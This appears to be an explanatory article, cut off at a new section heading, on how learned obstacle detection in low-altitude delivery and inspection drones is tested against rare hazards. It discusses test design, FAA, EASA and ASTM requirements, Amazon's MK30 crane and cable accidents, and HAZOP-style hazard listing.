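# Testing learned obstacle detection in low-altitude drones against rare hazards

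## How a drone detects obstacles and why rare hazards are hard to test

Small drones deliver parcels, inspect power lines and survey building sites, mostly below about 400 feet (120 metres). Trees, wires, cranes and birds are also found at these heights, and maps record only some of them. Amazon says its MK30 delivery drone may have to steer around trampolines and clotheslines that satellite images did not show. A drone that flies with no pilot watching it must detect such obstacles itself. Manufacturers increasingly use learned obstacle detection, in which a model is trained on examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. It tends to work best on obstacles that the examples cover well, so operators have most reason to worry about hazards that the examples barely cover, which are also the hardest to test.

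A hypothetical operator's drones fly 50,000 hours a year. One of them encounters an unmapped obstacle about once per 1,000 hours, or about 50 times a year. The operator must keep collisions with these obstacles below one per million hours, so fewer than one encounter in 1,000 may end in a collision. For this fleet, that is less than one collision in 20 years.

### From the sensor to the manoeuvre

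To avoid an obstacle such as a kite above a park, a drone must first detect it with a sensor. Cameras are the usual choice because they are light and cheap, and a pair of them can measure distance from the small difference between their views. Lidar times the return of laser pulses, while radar uses radio waves and ultrasound uses sound. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) describes the limits of cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras work less well in poor light, in smoke and around reflective surfaces. Lidar gives long range and fine detail but needs a lot of computing, and it also struggles in dense smoke. Radar works in the dark and measures speed directly, but it returns so few points that an object's size is hard to judge. With ultrasound, a sloping surface can deflect the echo away from the drone, according to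 a manual from DJI, the Chinese drone maker.

Carrying several sensors helps, but only up to a point. DJI's Matrice 400 has cameras, lidar, infrared and radar, but DJI lowers the speed at which it can sense power lines from 25 to 17 metres per second where 12-millimetre wires hang alongside the 21.6-millimetre main ones. DJI also warns that the aircraft cannot actively avoid fast-moving objects. Sensor placement matters too, because later stages of the system cannot recover an obstacle that the sensors miss. In one trial in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026), the drone hit an obstacle that lay in the gap between a sensor and the outer edge of the propellers.

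If the kite does show up in the camera image, a detector has to pick it out. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system flown on a six-rotor drone. The system is meant to keep the drone clear of other aircraft, a function called detect and avoid. Authorities often regulate this separately from avoiding ground obstacles, but the stages are much the same. Software aligns two consecutive frames to cancel out the camera's own movement. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numeric settings, then marks the likely centres of objects and estimates their size and distance. A second, smaller network re-examines each candidate and rejects any that does not look like an aircraft, so it could well reject a kite.

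The object also has to fill enough of the picture. Kapoor and colleagues use a minimum of 14 pixels for reliable tracking, which limits the usable distance to about 163 times the object's frontal diagonal. For the multirotor drone used as the intruder in their tests, the limit was 287 metres, or a little over 14 seconds of warning at a closing speed of 20 metres per second. For a kite one metre across, it would be 163 metres, or about eight seconds at the same speed, assuming, optimistically, that the network responds to kites as readily as to aircraft.

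One detection in one frame may be noise. A tracker therefore joins detections from successive frames into a path, which also gives the object's speed and direction, and only then does the avoidance software command a turn or a sidestep. Mandaokar and Rinner measured these last steps on a small quadrotor that dodged thrown balls. (Their detector groups radar points by a fixed rule and involves no training, but the timing problem is the same for a learned one.) They define a critical distance, the latest point at which the reaction can begin with clearance still assured:

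critical distance = safety radius + closing speed × (reaction time + time to move aside)

The system took 75 milliseconds from first detection to command, and the drone needed about 0.33 seconds to move. With a safety radius of 0.8 metres and a ball closing at 14.6 metres per second, the critical distance is about 6.7 metres. The ball covers about 4.8 metres of that while the drone moves and only about 1.1 metres while the system computes. A heavier drone that needs two seconds to move aside would cover 40 metres in that time at 20 metres per second.

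An encounter is an occasion on which the drone would hit an obstacle unless it detected and avoided it. A miss is an encounter in which the drone does not detect the obstacle early enough to avoid it. If the software first reports the kite when it is five metres away, the encounter is a miss, even though the kite would appear in a list of detections as correctly found.

### What training puts into a detector

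Engineers train a detector by running it on labelled pictures, the training data. An algorithm measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts the detector's numeric settings (the parameters) to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The detector learns whatever features separate the labelled objects from the rest in those particular pictures, which may not be the features a person would use to define the object. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that models trained on photographs taken from the ground rely on features such as car wheels and building fronts, which are not visible from straight above. Rewording the text that told the models what to look for did not close the performance gap between ground and aerial images.

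Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, a developer normally traces each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests of those lines. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this fails for a trained model. The model may have millions of parameters, whose values come from data rather than requirements, and different inputs use different subsets of them. The program that runs the network contains only arithmetic, so an inspector can't match a requirement that the drone detect kites to any particular lines of code. Durand and colleagues conclude that the model should be treated as a closed box and that the developer should demonstrate its performance across the conditions of use. Testing must then provide evidence that would otherwise come partly from code inspection.

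Some methods depend less on identifying the object. Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* (2019) describes using stereo vision for fixed objects such as chimneys and machine learning for moving ones such as paragliders. Stereo vision can detect a surface without identifying the object. In *SkyShield*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model to mark small cubes of the space ahead as occupied or free, because a detector with a preset list of categories cannot describe an obstacle outside the list. This should help with the kite itself but helps less with the string, because thin structures such as wires, poles and branches fill few pixels. Gao and colleagues report that existing models of this type lose these structures most easily. Their own model also learned from examples, so its performance still depends on what those examples covered.

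### What a test has to hold fixed

A fair test needs a held-out test set, which is data that the developer keeps out of training and out of every design decision. Developers use a third portion of the data, the validation set, for decisions such as choosing between two candidate models. In a runway detector that Durand and colleagues built, the test set was 3,488 of about 36,000 images, under a policy of keeping it away from the developers. No landing had images in both the training and test sets. Without this separation, a model can score well on a test frame because it was trained on a neighbouring video frame that is nearly identical.

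The test also has to cover a single release, meaning one frozen version of the model and its software, as flown. Engineers usually convert a model to fit the drone's small computer, and the conversion can slightly alter its performance, so the test has to use the converted version.

The operational design domain specifies the places, heights, weather, light and obstacles the system is meant to handle. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses it to guide data collection and later to monitor operations. A domain might be "daylight, below 120 metres, wind under 10 metres per second, no fog", followed by a list of obstacles. If the list includes only buildings, trees, cranes and people, the kite above the park is outside the domain, even though the drone may still encounter it.

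### Misses against false alarms

A false alarm is a reported obstacle that is not there or is no threat. Developers can nearly always reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. The detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and lowering the cut-off admits more real obstacles but also more shadows and reflections. The tracker involves a similar trade-off. In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019), a system that required an aircraft to appear in 31 successive frames gave no false alarms. Cutting the requirement to 16 frames allowed the system to detect aircraft at longer range but caused 48 false alarms an hour.

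False alarms are a safety problem. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a 2021 contest on flight recordings from Amazon, allowed at most one every two hours, on the grounds that a needless swerve takes the drone off its planned route and towards things its camera has not yet covered. They also frustrate people. A manual for DJI's Matrice 30 warns that flying away from strong sunlight may accidentally trigger avoidance, and recommends that the pilot fly home with caution and with the function disabled, which leaves the drone unable to avoid any obstacle on its own.

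Two entries from the same contestant on AIcrowd's final leaderboard show the trade-off between missed encounters and false alarms. One detected 95.1% of encounters with 0.30 false alarms an hour, and the other detected 91.3% with 0.23. Over the invented operator's 50,000 hours a year, the first would produce about 15,000 false alarms, compared with 50 real encounters. The second would produce nearly 4,000 fewer false alarms but miss about two more encounters. Either would miss more than two encounters a year, while the target is less than one collision in 20 years. The contest dealt with aircraft at hundreds of metres, so the figures for a system that detects kites and cranes will differ, but false alarms are still likely to far outnumber real encounters because almost every hour of flight contains none. A miss rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that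 reported an obstacle in every frame would miss nothing.

### Three kinds of rare hazard

An edge case is a rare object, condition or combination that the drone may meet in service but that its data cover barely or not at all. The term includes three different problems.

One kind of rare hazard is an object missing from the training data, such as a sheet of plastic blown off a building site or an animal that nobody thought to photograph from the air. For cars, *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the examples of a dead animal on the road and an object flying towards the vehicle. *DroneGround* (2026) tested the effect of missing data directly on a related task, identifying what a drone is carrying. It left every gun-related load out of the training data, then tested models on those loads. The detector with a fixed list of categories failed, but a model that combines vision with language often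 gave a general description, such as a drone carrying a payload. So a learned model can respond sensibly to something new, and part of the problem is forcing every object into a preset list. For obstacle avoidance, it would be enough to recognise that something is there.

A disturbance can create a hazard even when the obstacle is familiar. If a gust hits a drone as it approaches a mast, it tips the camera, and Gao and colleagues note that pitch and roll make a model worse at detecting such thin structures. The gust also leaves the drone with less acceleration for avoiding the mast. In Mandaokar and Rinner's model, the time to move aside grows with the square root of the distance divided by the available acceleration, so a gust that halves the available sideways acceleration lengthens the sidestep by about 40%. Rain and fog mainly affect the sensors.

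The third kind is a combination of ordinary conditions, such as hovering a metre above water. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, published a case of trouble with a DJI drone over water. The cause remained uncertain, but the suggested explanation was that the air-pressure and infrared sensors gave different heights because the moving, poorly reflective surface made the infrared reading unreliable.

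Few recordings contain several difficult conditions at once. In the Amazon recordings, 19% of targets are below the horizon, 5% of sequences have poor visibility, and 5% have backlighting or glare. If these were independent, which is only a rough assumption, all three would occur together in about two of the 4,943 sequences. Background alone can make a large difference. Kapoor and colleagues trained their detector on these recordings. In simulation, their drone came unsafely close to the other aircraft in 10% of runs when that aircraft was above the horizon and in 91% when it was below. The shortage of below-horizon examples may be part of the reason, though clutter behind a small target makes it harder to find in any case.

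EASA's glossary instead defines an edge case as rare on one parameter of the operational design domain, and a "corner case" as rare on each of at least two. Neither definition quite fits the example of the drone above the water. Each condition in that example is common on its own, so a tester who checks coverage one parameter at a time would find nothing missing.

### Why the evidence is scarce and does not keep

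Ordinary flying gives little evidence about rare hazards because drones seldom meet them. Amazon flew the MK30 for 1,070 hours on more than 6,300 flights. At the hypothetical operator's rate, that many hours would produce about one encounter with an unmapped obstacle, and it would probably not be a kite. Even a year of service may not reveal a poor detector. Suppose the operator's detector misses one encounter in 100, ten times the rate the target allows if every miss causes a collision. It would still have about a 60% chance of detecting the obstacle in all 50 of a year's encounters. Testers therefore have to create encounters, in staged flights or in simulation, and show that the staged or simulated obstacles are enough like real ones.

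The other difficulty is that retraining changes the system being tested. Durand and colleagues describe data sets as constantly changing, as developers add examples of failures, correct labels and drop recordings from old sensors. If a model misses a kite, retraining it on pictures of kites can change any of its parameters, so the new release may detect kites but do worse on something the old release handled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines one such trade-off, between performance in fog and performance under a clear sky. The earlier test results still describe the old release, but developers need further evidence to show how much of them applies to the new one.

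Retraining on pictures from the held-out set also weakens the test, because a good score on a picture the detector has trained on proves very little. Durand and colleagues would therefore tell developers the general character of a failure but withhold the failing examples. Withholding them does little harm for common objects, because more pictures are easy to get. But an operator with only six recordings of kites has to decide whether to use each one for training or testing the next release.

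## What regulators ask operators and makers to show

An operator with only six recordings of kites still has to convince an aviation authority that its drones are safe to fly. The evidence an authority will accept depends on the country and the kind of approval, but in both the United States and Europe, nearly all the avoidance figures an operator has to meet concern other aircraft. So the operator mostly has to work out for itself how reliably a drone must avoid a crane or a kite, and then justify that figure to the authority.

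### Waivers and exemptions in the United States

Part 107, the main US rule for small commercial drones, requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone. An operator that wants to fly the drone out of sight applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a waiver. Heavier drones and many delivery services need an exemption under a separate law, Section 44807. Either way, the applicant describes the operation and what could go wrong, and explains how it will limit the risk. FAA staff then decide whether the explanation is good enough, so two operators can win approval with quite different evidence.

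In April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use a newer power to waive any of its regulations for a drone operation. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority*, applicants must show that the operation would not adversely affect safety, or that it would be as safe as it would be under the waived rule, but they no longer have to show that the public would benefit. For a drone flying out of sight, the natural comparison is with a drone that a pilot is watching. This comparison is hard to quantify without knowing how often a watching pilot fails to notice a cable.

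Some waivers remove the need to detect other aircraft. Titan Protection and Consulting, a drone security company in Kansas, has a nationwide waiver to fly up to 50 feet above the ground or above the highest object on a property. Most other aircraft stay above 400 feet. Titan's president told Aerospace America that the company can operate safely and cheaply this way because it does not need a detect-and-avoid system. The height limit makes sense for avoiding aircraft, but it keeps the drone at the height of trees, wires and cranes and does nothing to reduce the risk of hitting them.

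### The proposed Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would cover flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load. The FAA calls the rule performance-based, meaning it sets the required result and leaves the choice of equipment to industry.

Part 108 would give makers and operators separate duties. At present a maker can seek a type certificate, and for some drones the FAA has accepted long series of durability and reliability flights as evidence. Under Part 108 the maker would instead test the aircraft against FAA-accepted industry standards, then sign a declaration of compliance. It would have to keep its test data and a record of each configuration, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The operator would need a permit for lower-risk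 work or a certificate for larger fleets and heavier aircraft. In either case it would also need FAA approval of the area where it flies, and would have to "identify and mitigate any hazards", including an unmapped crane.

The requirements for avoiding aircraft are more specific, and the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened part of the proposal for comment, summarises them. Drones would yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out, the standard equipment, or an approved alternative. They would have to detect and avoid non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and in Category 5 areas, the most densely populated of five categories. Elsewhere, a drone would generally have right of way over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting,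 unless that aircraft was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

Over most of the country, then, a drone could meet its duties towards aircraft with a radio receiver and no camera. But cranes and kites do not broadcast, and they are as hazardous outside Class B airspace as inside it. An operator that bought only the equipment needed to avoid aircraft could therefore have nothing on board that detects obstacles.

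The final rule may differ from the proposal. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA counted dealt with right of way, and in January 2026 the agency asked for further comments on devices that broadcast position. AVweb reports that on 3 December 2026 the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The legal deadline for publishing it is 7 December. The text matters particularly to operators flying on waivers, because the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry associations told the FAA that it had given no clear path from the old system to the new one, and they asked for credit for safe flying under existing waivers. That credit should probably be small for rare obstacles, since even a drone with a poor detector can fly for a year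 without a collision.

### Europe's risk assessment for drones

In Europe, an operator whose flights are too risky for the simplest category usually carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then rates the risk of meeting crewed aircraft in the airspace it will use. The two ratings together give a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the operation meets a list of safety objectives, such as crew training and design for bad weather. At the lower levels the operator can declare that it meets some of these objectives, but at the higher levels an outside body has to check.

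An obstacle collision is one of many ways to lose control of the drone. Version 2.5 of SORA links each level to a tolerable rate of loss of control, from one per 10 flight hours at level I to one per million at level VI. If the drones had no obstacle detection and every collision caused a loss of control, the invented operator's one encounter per 1,000 hours would by itself reach the tolerable rate at level III. At level IV, where the tolerable rate is one per 10,000 hours, the drones would have to avoid at least 90% of the obstacles even if nothing else caused a loss of control.

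SORA therefore limits obstacle collisions, but only indirectly. The operator's own target of one per million hours is a hundred times stricter than the level IV allowance for all causes combined. An operator could meet that allowance with a detector that misses every cable, provided that cables are rare along its routes and its motors are reliable.

### What EASA asks of a learned model

SORA was designed for drones in general, so it provides little on how to check a model that learned from examples. EASA covers that in a separate concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, published in March 2024, is non-binding guidance for applicants, although EASA can use its contents in individual certification projects. The paper applies to systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person (Level 2).

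A delivery drone that swerves with nobody watching fits neither level very well. At Level 2 the system can make decisions automatically, but a human oversees them. On Mandaokar and Rinner's drone, the software commands a dodge within 75 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to oversee usefully. Such a system looks more like Level 3, advanced automation, which EASA did not cover until it proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. That draft includes operations in which the human is remote or absent, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. Makers of obstacle detection can still use Issue 02, because the technical questions about the model are much the same at every level.

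EASA separates the operating conditions of the whole drone from the operational design domain of the model inside it. The drone's conditions might include wind of up to 10 metres per second. The model's domain has to express that wind as a range of camera tilt and image blur, because these are what the wind changes in the model's input. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the choice of data follows from the model's domain. A domain that includes cranes in low sun therefore calls for pictures of cranes in low sun. The paper's 2025 preprint proposes its own method for defining these domains, on the grounds that developers get no further guidance on how to do it.

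Two of EASA's data requirements are hard to meet together when hazards are rare. Data are representative if their mix resembles what the model will receive in service, and complete if they sufficiently cover the whole stated domain. Suppose one unmapped obstacle in 200 is a kite. A representative set of 2,000 encounters would contain about ten kites, far too few to measure how well the model detects them. To make the set complete, the developer has to add kites deliberately. The mix then no longer matches real service, so the developer needs to report kites separately or weight the results by how often kites actually occur.

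EASA uses "robustness" to mean maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. Part of this is stability, which means, for example, that the model should still detect a crane when the picture is slightly brighter. The rest is performance in adverse conditions such as glare or a dirty lens. Besides testing the converted model on held-out data, verification includes recording how much of the domain the tests covered. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

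None of this guidance sets a required detection rate. The applicant derives one from its safety assessment, and EASA expects more evidence where more depends on the model. This is reasonable for guidance that covers uses ranging from landing aids to damage inspection, but a maker could follow every step with a miss rate of one in ten or one in 10,000, depending on what its safety assessment required.

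EASA has begun to turn the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and opened it for three months of comments, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets up a general framework, which will be adapted to each branch of aviation later. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists both of the main European drone regulations among those to be amended, but they do not yet refer to the draft specifications. EASA had promised a second proposal for 2026, but its September conference paper lists only the first among its recent work, and no second one seems to have appeared since.

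### Scoring detect and avoid with a risk ratio

For avoiding aircraft, the industry does have a numerical standard. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes F3442, which sets performance requirements for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones at low altitude. It does not prescribe a sensor. The main score is the risk ratio, which compares the same set of encounters with and without the system:

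risk ratio = collision risk with the system ÷ collision risk without it

Actual collisions are too rare to count, even in simulation, so testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Suppose a maker simulates 10,000 encounters, and 1,000 end in a near mid-air collision with the system switched off. With it on, the system fails to prevent 170 of these and its own manoeuvres cause 30 new ones, for a total of 200. The risk ratio is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. F3442 allows up to 0.30 against aircraft that do not broadcast their position and 0.18 against those that do, so this system would meet the first limit and narrowly miss the second. SORA uses the same kind of ratio, with limits of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.1 as the airspace becomes riskier.

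The ratio usefully counts the harm done by needless swerves, at least when they lead to near collisions. But it is an average, so it depends on which encounters are included. In Kapoor and colleagues' simulations, the rate of unsafe approaches was 10% above the horizon and 91% below it. As an illustration, if every run would have ended badly without the system, and 19% of encounters were below the horizon, as in Amazon's recordings, the overall ratio would be about 0.25. With a ceiling of 0.30, the system would pass even though it hardly works against aircraft below the horizon.

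The same arithmetic works for obstacles. Without the system, every encounter would end in a collision, so the risk ratio is the share of encounters that still do with it. The invented operator needs that ratio below 0.001. With a system that only just met the 0.30 ceiling, the fleet would hit about 15 of the 50 obstacles it encounters each year.

F3442 can set a looser figure partly because a near mid-air collision is usually not a collision. The other pilot may also see the drone and turn away, which a crane cannot do, and procedures keep many aircraft out of the drone's path. But a drone that hits a helicopter may kill everyone aboard, while one that hits a crane may only destroy itself, so there is no reason to assume that the figure for obstacles should always be stricter. The right figure depends on what is below the drone, how much the drone weighs and how often it meets obstacles.

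### The missing mark for other obstacles

In the table, "none" means that there is no figure specifically for animals, debris, cables or cranes.

| Rule or standard | Standing in early December 2026 | Figure for avoiding aircraft | Figure for avoiding other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US waivers and exemptions | In use | Depends on the case | No common figure |
| Part 108 | Proposed, final text under review | Duty to detect, with no figure in the FAA's summaries | None in the FAA's summaries |
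| SORA | In use | Risk ratio of 0.66, 0.33 or 0.1 | None, only a rate for loss of control from all causes |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | None, the applicant derives it | None, the applicant derives it |
| ASTM F3442 | Published standard | Risk ratio of 0.30 or 0.18 | None |

The gap has already come up in the debate over Part 108. On 1 October 2025, days before the first comment period closed, two of Amazon's MK30 drones flew into the same construction crane in quick succession. An article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, presented the crashes as a lesson in the limits of relying on technology to notice things. But in its formal comments, AOPA (2025), the association proposed requiring drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, crewed and uncrewed, to a level set by the FAA, which would not cover obstacles such as cranes.

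Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that Amazon told the FAA every drone under Part 108 should have detect and avoid, partly because of birds, kites and other unexpected obstacles. Wing, a rival delivery company, opposes a general requirement to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. It argues that the equipment adds weight and complexity without a matching safety benefit in every kind of operation. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Amazon's drones already carry such a system and a requirement would impose the cost on competitors such as Wing. Wing's argument concerns aircraft and is much weaker for obstacles, because an operator can't rely on cranes to broadcast their positions.

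### Whether performance-based rules are enough

The usual argument for performance-based rules is that technology changes faster than regulation. At the FAA's listening sessions in January 2026, some attendees warned that prescriptive requirements would hold the industry back, and asked for rules that were not tied to specific technologies. Their concern is reasonable for obstacle detection. A rule that required stereo cameras would give makers little reason to add radar, and a rule that required a particular type of neural network would be out of date before the FAA finalized it. It also makes sense for the evidence to vary with the operation, since a crop sprayer over an empty field does not need the same proof that it can avoid a kite as a parcel drone over a town.

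In *The Fine Print of Part 108*, an opinion article for energy companies, Ernst objects that makers would help write the standards and then declare their own compliance, with no clear outside check.

The objection is stronger for learned models, because a maker that chooses its own test pictures can raise its score by leaving out those of thin cables against a dark hillside, and the declaration would look the same.

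The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, opposes "black box" systems whose processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out most learned obstacle detection, however well it performed, because the workings of a trained model are largely opaque. A regulator that accepts learned detection must therefore judge it largely by performance, so the choice of tests and the independence of the tester matter more than they would for ordinary software.

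The more basic problem is that a performance-based rule needs a required level of performance, and none has been set for obstacles other than aircraft. Regulators would find it hard to set a single miss rate for all operators, because one working around building sites might meet ten times as many obstacles as the operator in the invented example and need a miss rate ten times lower to reach the same target. But a regulator could set a tolerable collision rate for a given drone weight and population density, and require each operator to derive its miss rate from that. It could also require separate results for cables, cranes and animals, so that good performance on one could not hide failures on another.

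Part 108 would produce some of the data needed to set such a figure. Operators would report their flight hours and any operation that caused more than $500 of property damage, so the FAA could estimate how often drones cause such damage. The fact sheet doesn't list any report for obstacles that a drone avoided or that it passed safely only by luck. Without those reports, the FAA could not tell whether a low damage rate came from good detection or from a lack of obstacles. Operators would have to log these encounters themselves.

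They would also need the maker's help. The maker would hold the test data, while the operator would have the duty to mitigate hazards, and the fact sheet mentions no obligation on the maker to share the data. An operator buying drones for the invented fleet would benefit from a contract that requires the maker to share it, including results for each release by obstacle type and a statement of who chose the test cases.

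## Listing the hazards to test

Neither American nor European rules specify which obstacles an operator must test against, so the operator has to draw up its own list. Accident records and flight logs describe real events in detail, but there are few of them, and they leave out anything that no drone has met yet. Analysis can fill some of the gaps, because people can think of a goose or a sheet of plastic before a drone flies into one, but it won't show how often drones will meet such hazards.

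### The crane at Tolleson

The fullest public record is of the crane that two Amazon MK30 drones hit in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote a factual account of each collision, and NTSB Reports, an independent site, reproduces both.

The mobile crane arrived at 05:30. Amazon's ground crew normally scanned the area from a rooftop in the morning and at about midday. That day the crew did the morning scan at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, about four hours before the next scan was due.

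The first drone left the delivery centre at 09:47:24, turned east and flew at its planned height of about 200 feet. Its flight data stop at 09:49:03, about 150 feet west of the crane, when it was still heading east at that height. The crane operator, who put the crane's height at about 197 feet, felt the impact and stopped work. The second drone set off in the same direction at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the collision. It hit the crane at 09:58, while the operator was still assessing the first strike. According to the second account on NTSB Reports, this drone dropped from about 200 to 60 feet in its last four seconds of data. Contact ended 160 feet beyond the crane, so the drop was probably the fall after the impact rather than an attempt to dodge. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

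In *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, Niles quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". Amazon nevertheless added visual inspections for cranes. CNN (2025) reported the statement alongside Amazon's claim that the MK30 has a "sophisticated on-board detect and avoid system". Critics found the statement and the claim hard to reconcile. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, suggested that either the detection system had blind spots for construction equipment or Amazon's route planning took too little account of temporary obstacles. One of Niles's readers had assumed that the supporting technology would include collision avoidance.

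Both sides could be right. If Amazon relied on the rooftop scan to find cranes and designed the onboard system for other things, each drone may have worked exactly as intended, and the weakness was in the plan for the whole operation. The NTSB's account can't settle this, because it contains nothing about what the cameras recorded, what the software detected or whether it commanded a turn. At least four explanations fit the first drone's track:

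- The detector never picked out the boom.
- It detected the boom too late.
- It detected the boom, but the software judged that a drone at 200 feet would clear a crane of 197 feet.
- Obstacle detection was not in use at that stage of the flight.

The crane operator also put both impacts at 150 to 165 feet, well below the height in the flight data. It is unclear from the account why nobody kept the second drone on the ground.

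Each explanation suggests a different test, so for a hazard list it only needs to be plausible. One test would use a thin lattice boom against a bright sky. Another would put the top of a crane within a few feet of the planned height, where a small altitude error matters. A third would place a crane in front of the drone with the sun ahead and to the right, as it was for both drones when they were flying east in mid-morning. The day was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility. The NTSB does not mention glare, and it may have played no part, but adding this test takes little extra work.

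### Cables and a wall

Three later MK30 accidents happened during vertical flight. On 18 November 2025, a drone was climbing out of a customer's yard in Waco, Texas, after a delivery when a propeller caught an overhead internet cable. The motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon said, "This was not a crash." The FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB did not, and called the incident a "non-action event", according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The incident belongs on the list however it is classified, because the drone failed to avoid a cable.

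On 4 February 2026 an Amazon drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that the drone was flying vertically at the time. In *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, Ryan reports that a witness saw it move slowly towards the building before pieces fell off. Amazon said it was investigating the cause. An apartment building is unlikely to be missing from the drone's map, so a position error or a gust could explain the collision as well as a detection failure. The operator should list all three until it knows more.

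The latest accident was on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, about 40 minutes before sunset. The customer told WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* that the drone had dropped off its package and was leaving when it hit a fibre-optic line from below and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's garage. CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* reports that, according to the local electricity company, the drone got tangled in an electric line. The accounts are compatible, since the customer also saw the drone wedge itself between the garage roof and a power cable. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the FAA and the NTSB are both investigating. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*,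 Michael Healander, whose company coordinates drone traffic, said that some places are not mapped well enough and suggested more detection on the aircraft to prevent a repeat.

At both Waco and Huntington Woods, the drone rose into the cable from below. If the list entry is only "cable", a tester will probably fly the drone forwards at a cable and record how soon it reacts. A drone could pass that test and still fail to detect a cable above it while climbing. A better entry would be "thin cable overhead, drone climbing from a yard, low sun". Each entry should give at least the obstacle, the phase of flight, the direction of approach and the light.

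These records are also a skewed sample, because all four cases are encounters that went wrong and all come from one company whose accidents make the news. Amazon delivers almost 6,000 packages a day, so its drones may have avoided many cables that appear in no public record. The operator's own log should therefore include every encounter, whether or not the drone avoided the obstacle.

### How guide-word analysis works

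Engineers in the process industries have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) since the 1970s. In a HAZOP, a team divides a plant into parts, lists the properties of each part, and applies a set of short guide words to them. "No" applied to flow might mean a blocked pipe, and "more" applied to pressure might mean a burst one. The guide words prompt ideas, but the team still has to work out what each combination would mean.

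In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues spent a year applying the method to computer vision. They divided the path of visual information, from the light source to the software, into seven parts: light sources, the air or other medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Pairing the 52 properties of these parts with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. For each one, the analysts asked what it could mean, what would follow, and how that could harm the result. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture means a plain surface that looks uniform in the picture, so a stereo system cannot match points between its two views. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, so the final checklist has 947 entries.

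A team can use the checklist to find gaps in an existing test set. Six experts went through it for stereo vision and judged 289 entries relevant. They searched three well-known collections of test images for these hazards. The best collection, KITTI, had 194 image pairs from road scenes and contained 76 of the hazards, or about a quarter. Effects caused by several light sources, by the medium or by the sensor were often missing from all three.

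Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the experts had picked out real difficulties. They marked the hazardous areas in the pictures and ran six stereo algorithms on each picture. Error rates in those areas were between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole picture, depending on the algorithm and the picture collection. The results for the KITTI collection are the least reliable, partly because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also measured shiny and dark surfaces poorly. All six algorithms followed rules written by engineers, and a learned detector may fail on different things. An operator should therefore use the checklist to choose tests rather than to predict which ones the detector will fail.

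For learned detection, it makes sense to treat the training data as another part of the system. "No" could mean that the data contain no cranes, and "less" that they contain cranes only at midday. "Other than" could mean that someone labelled a crane as a building.

### Applying it to a bird and a plastic sheet

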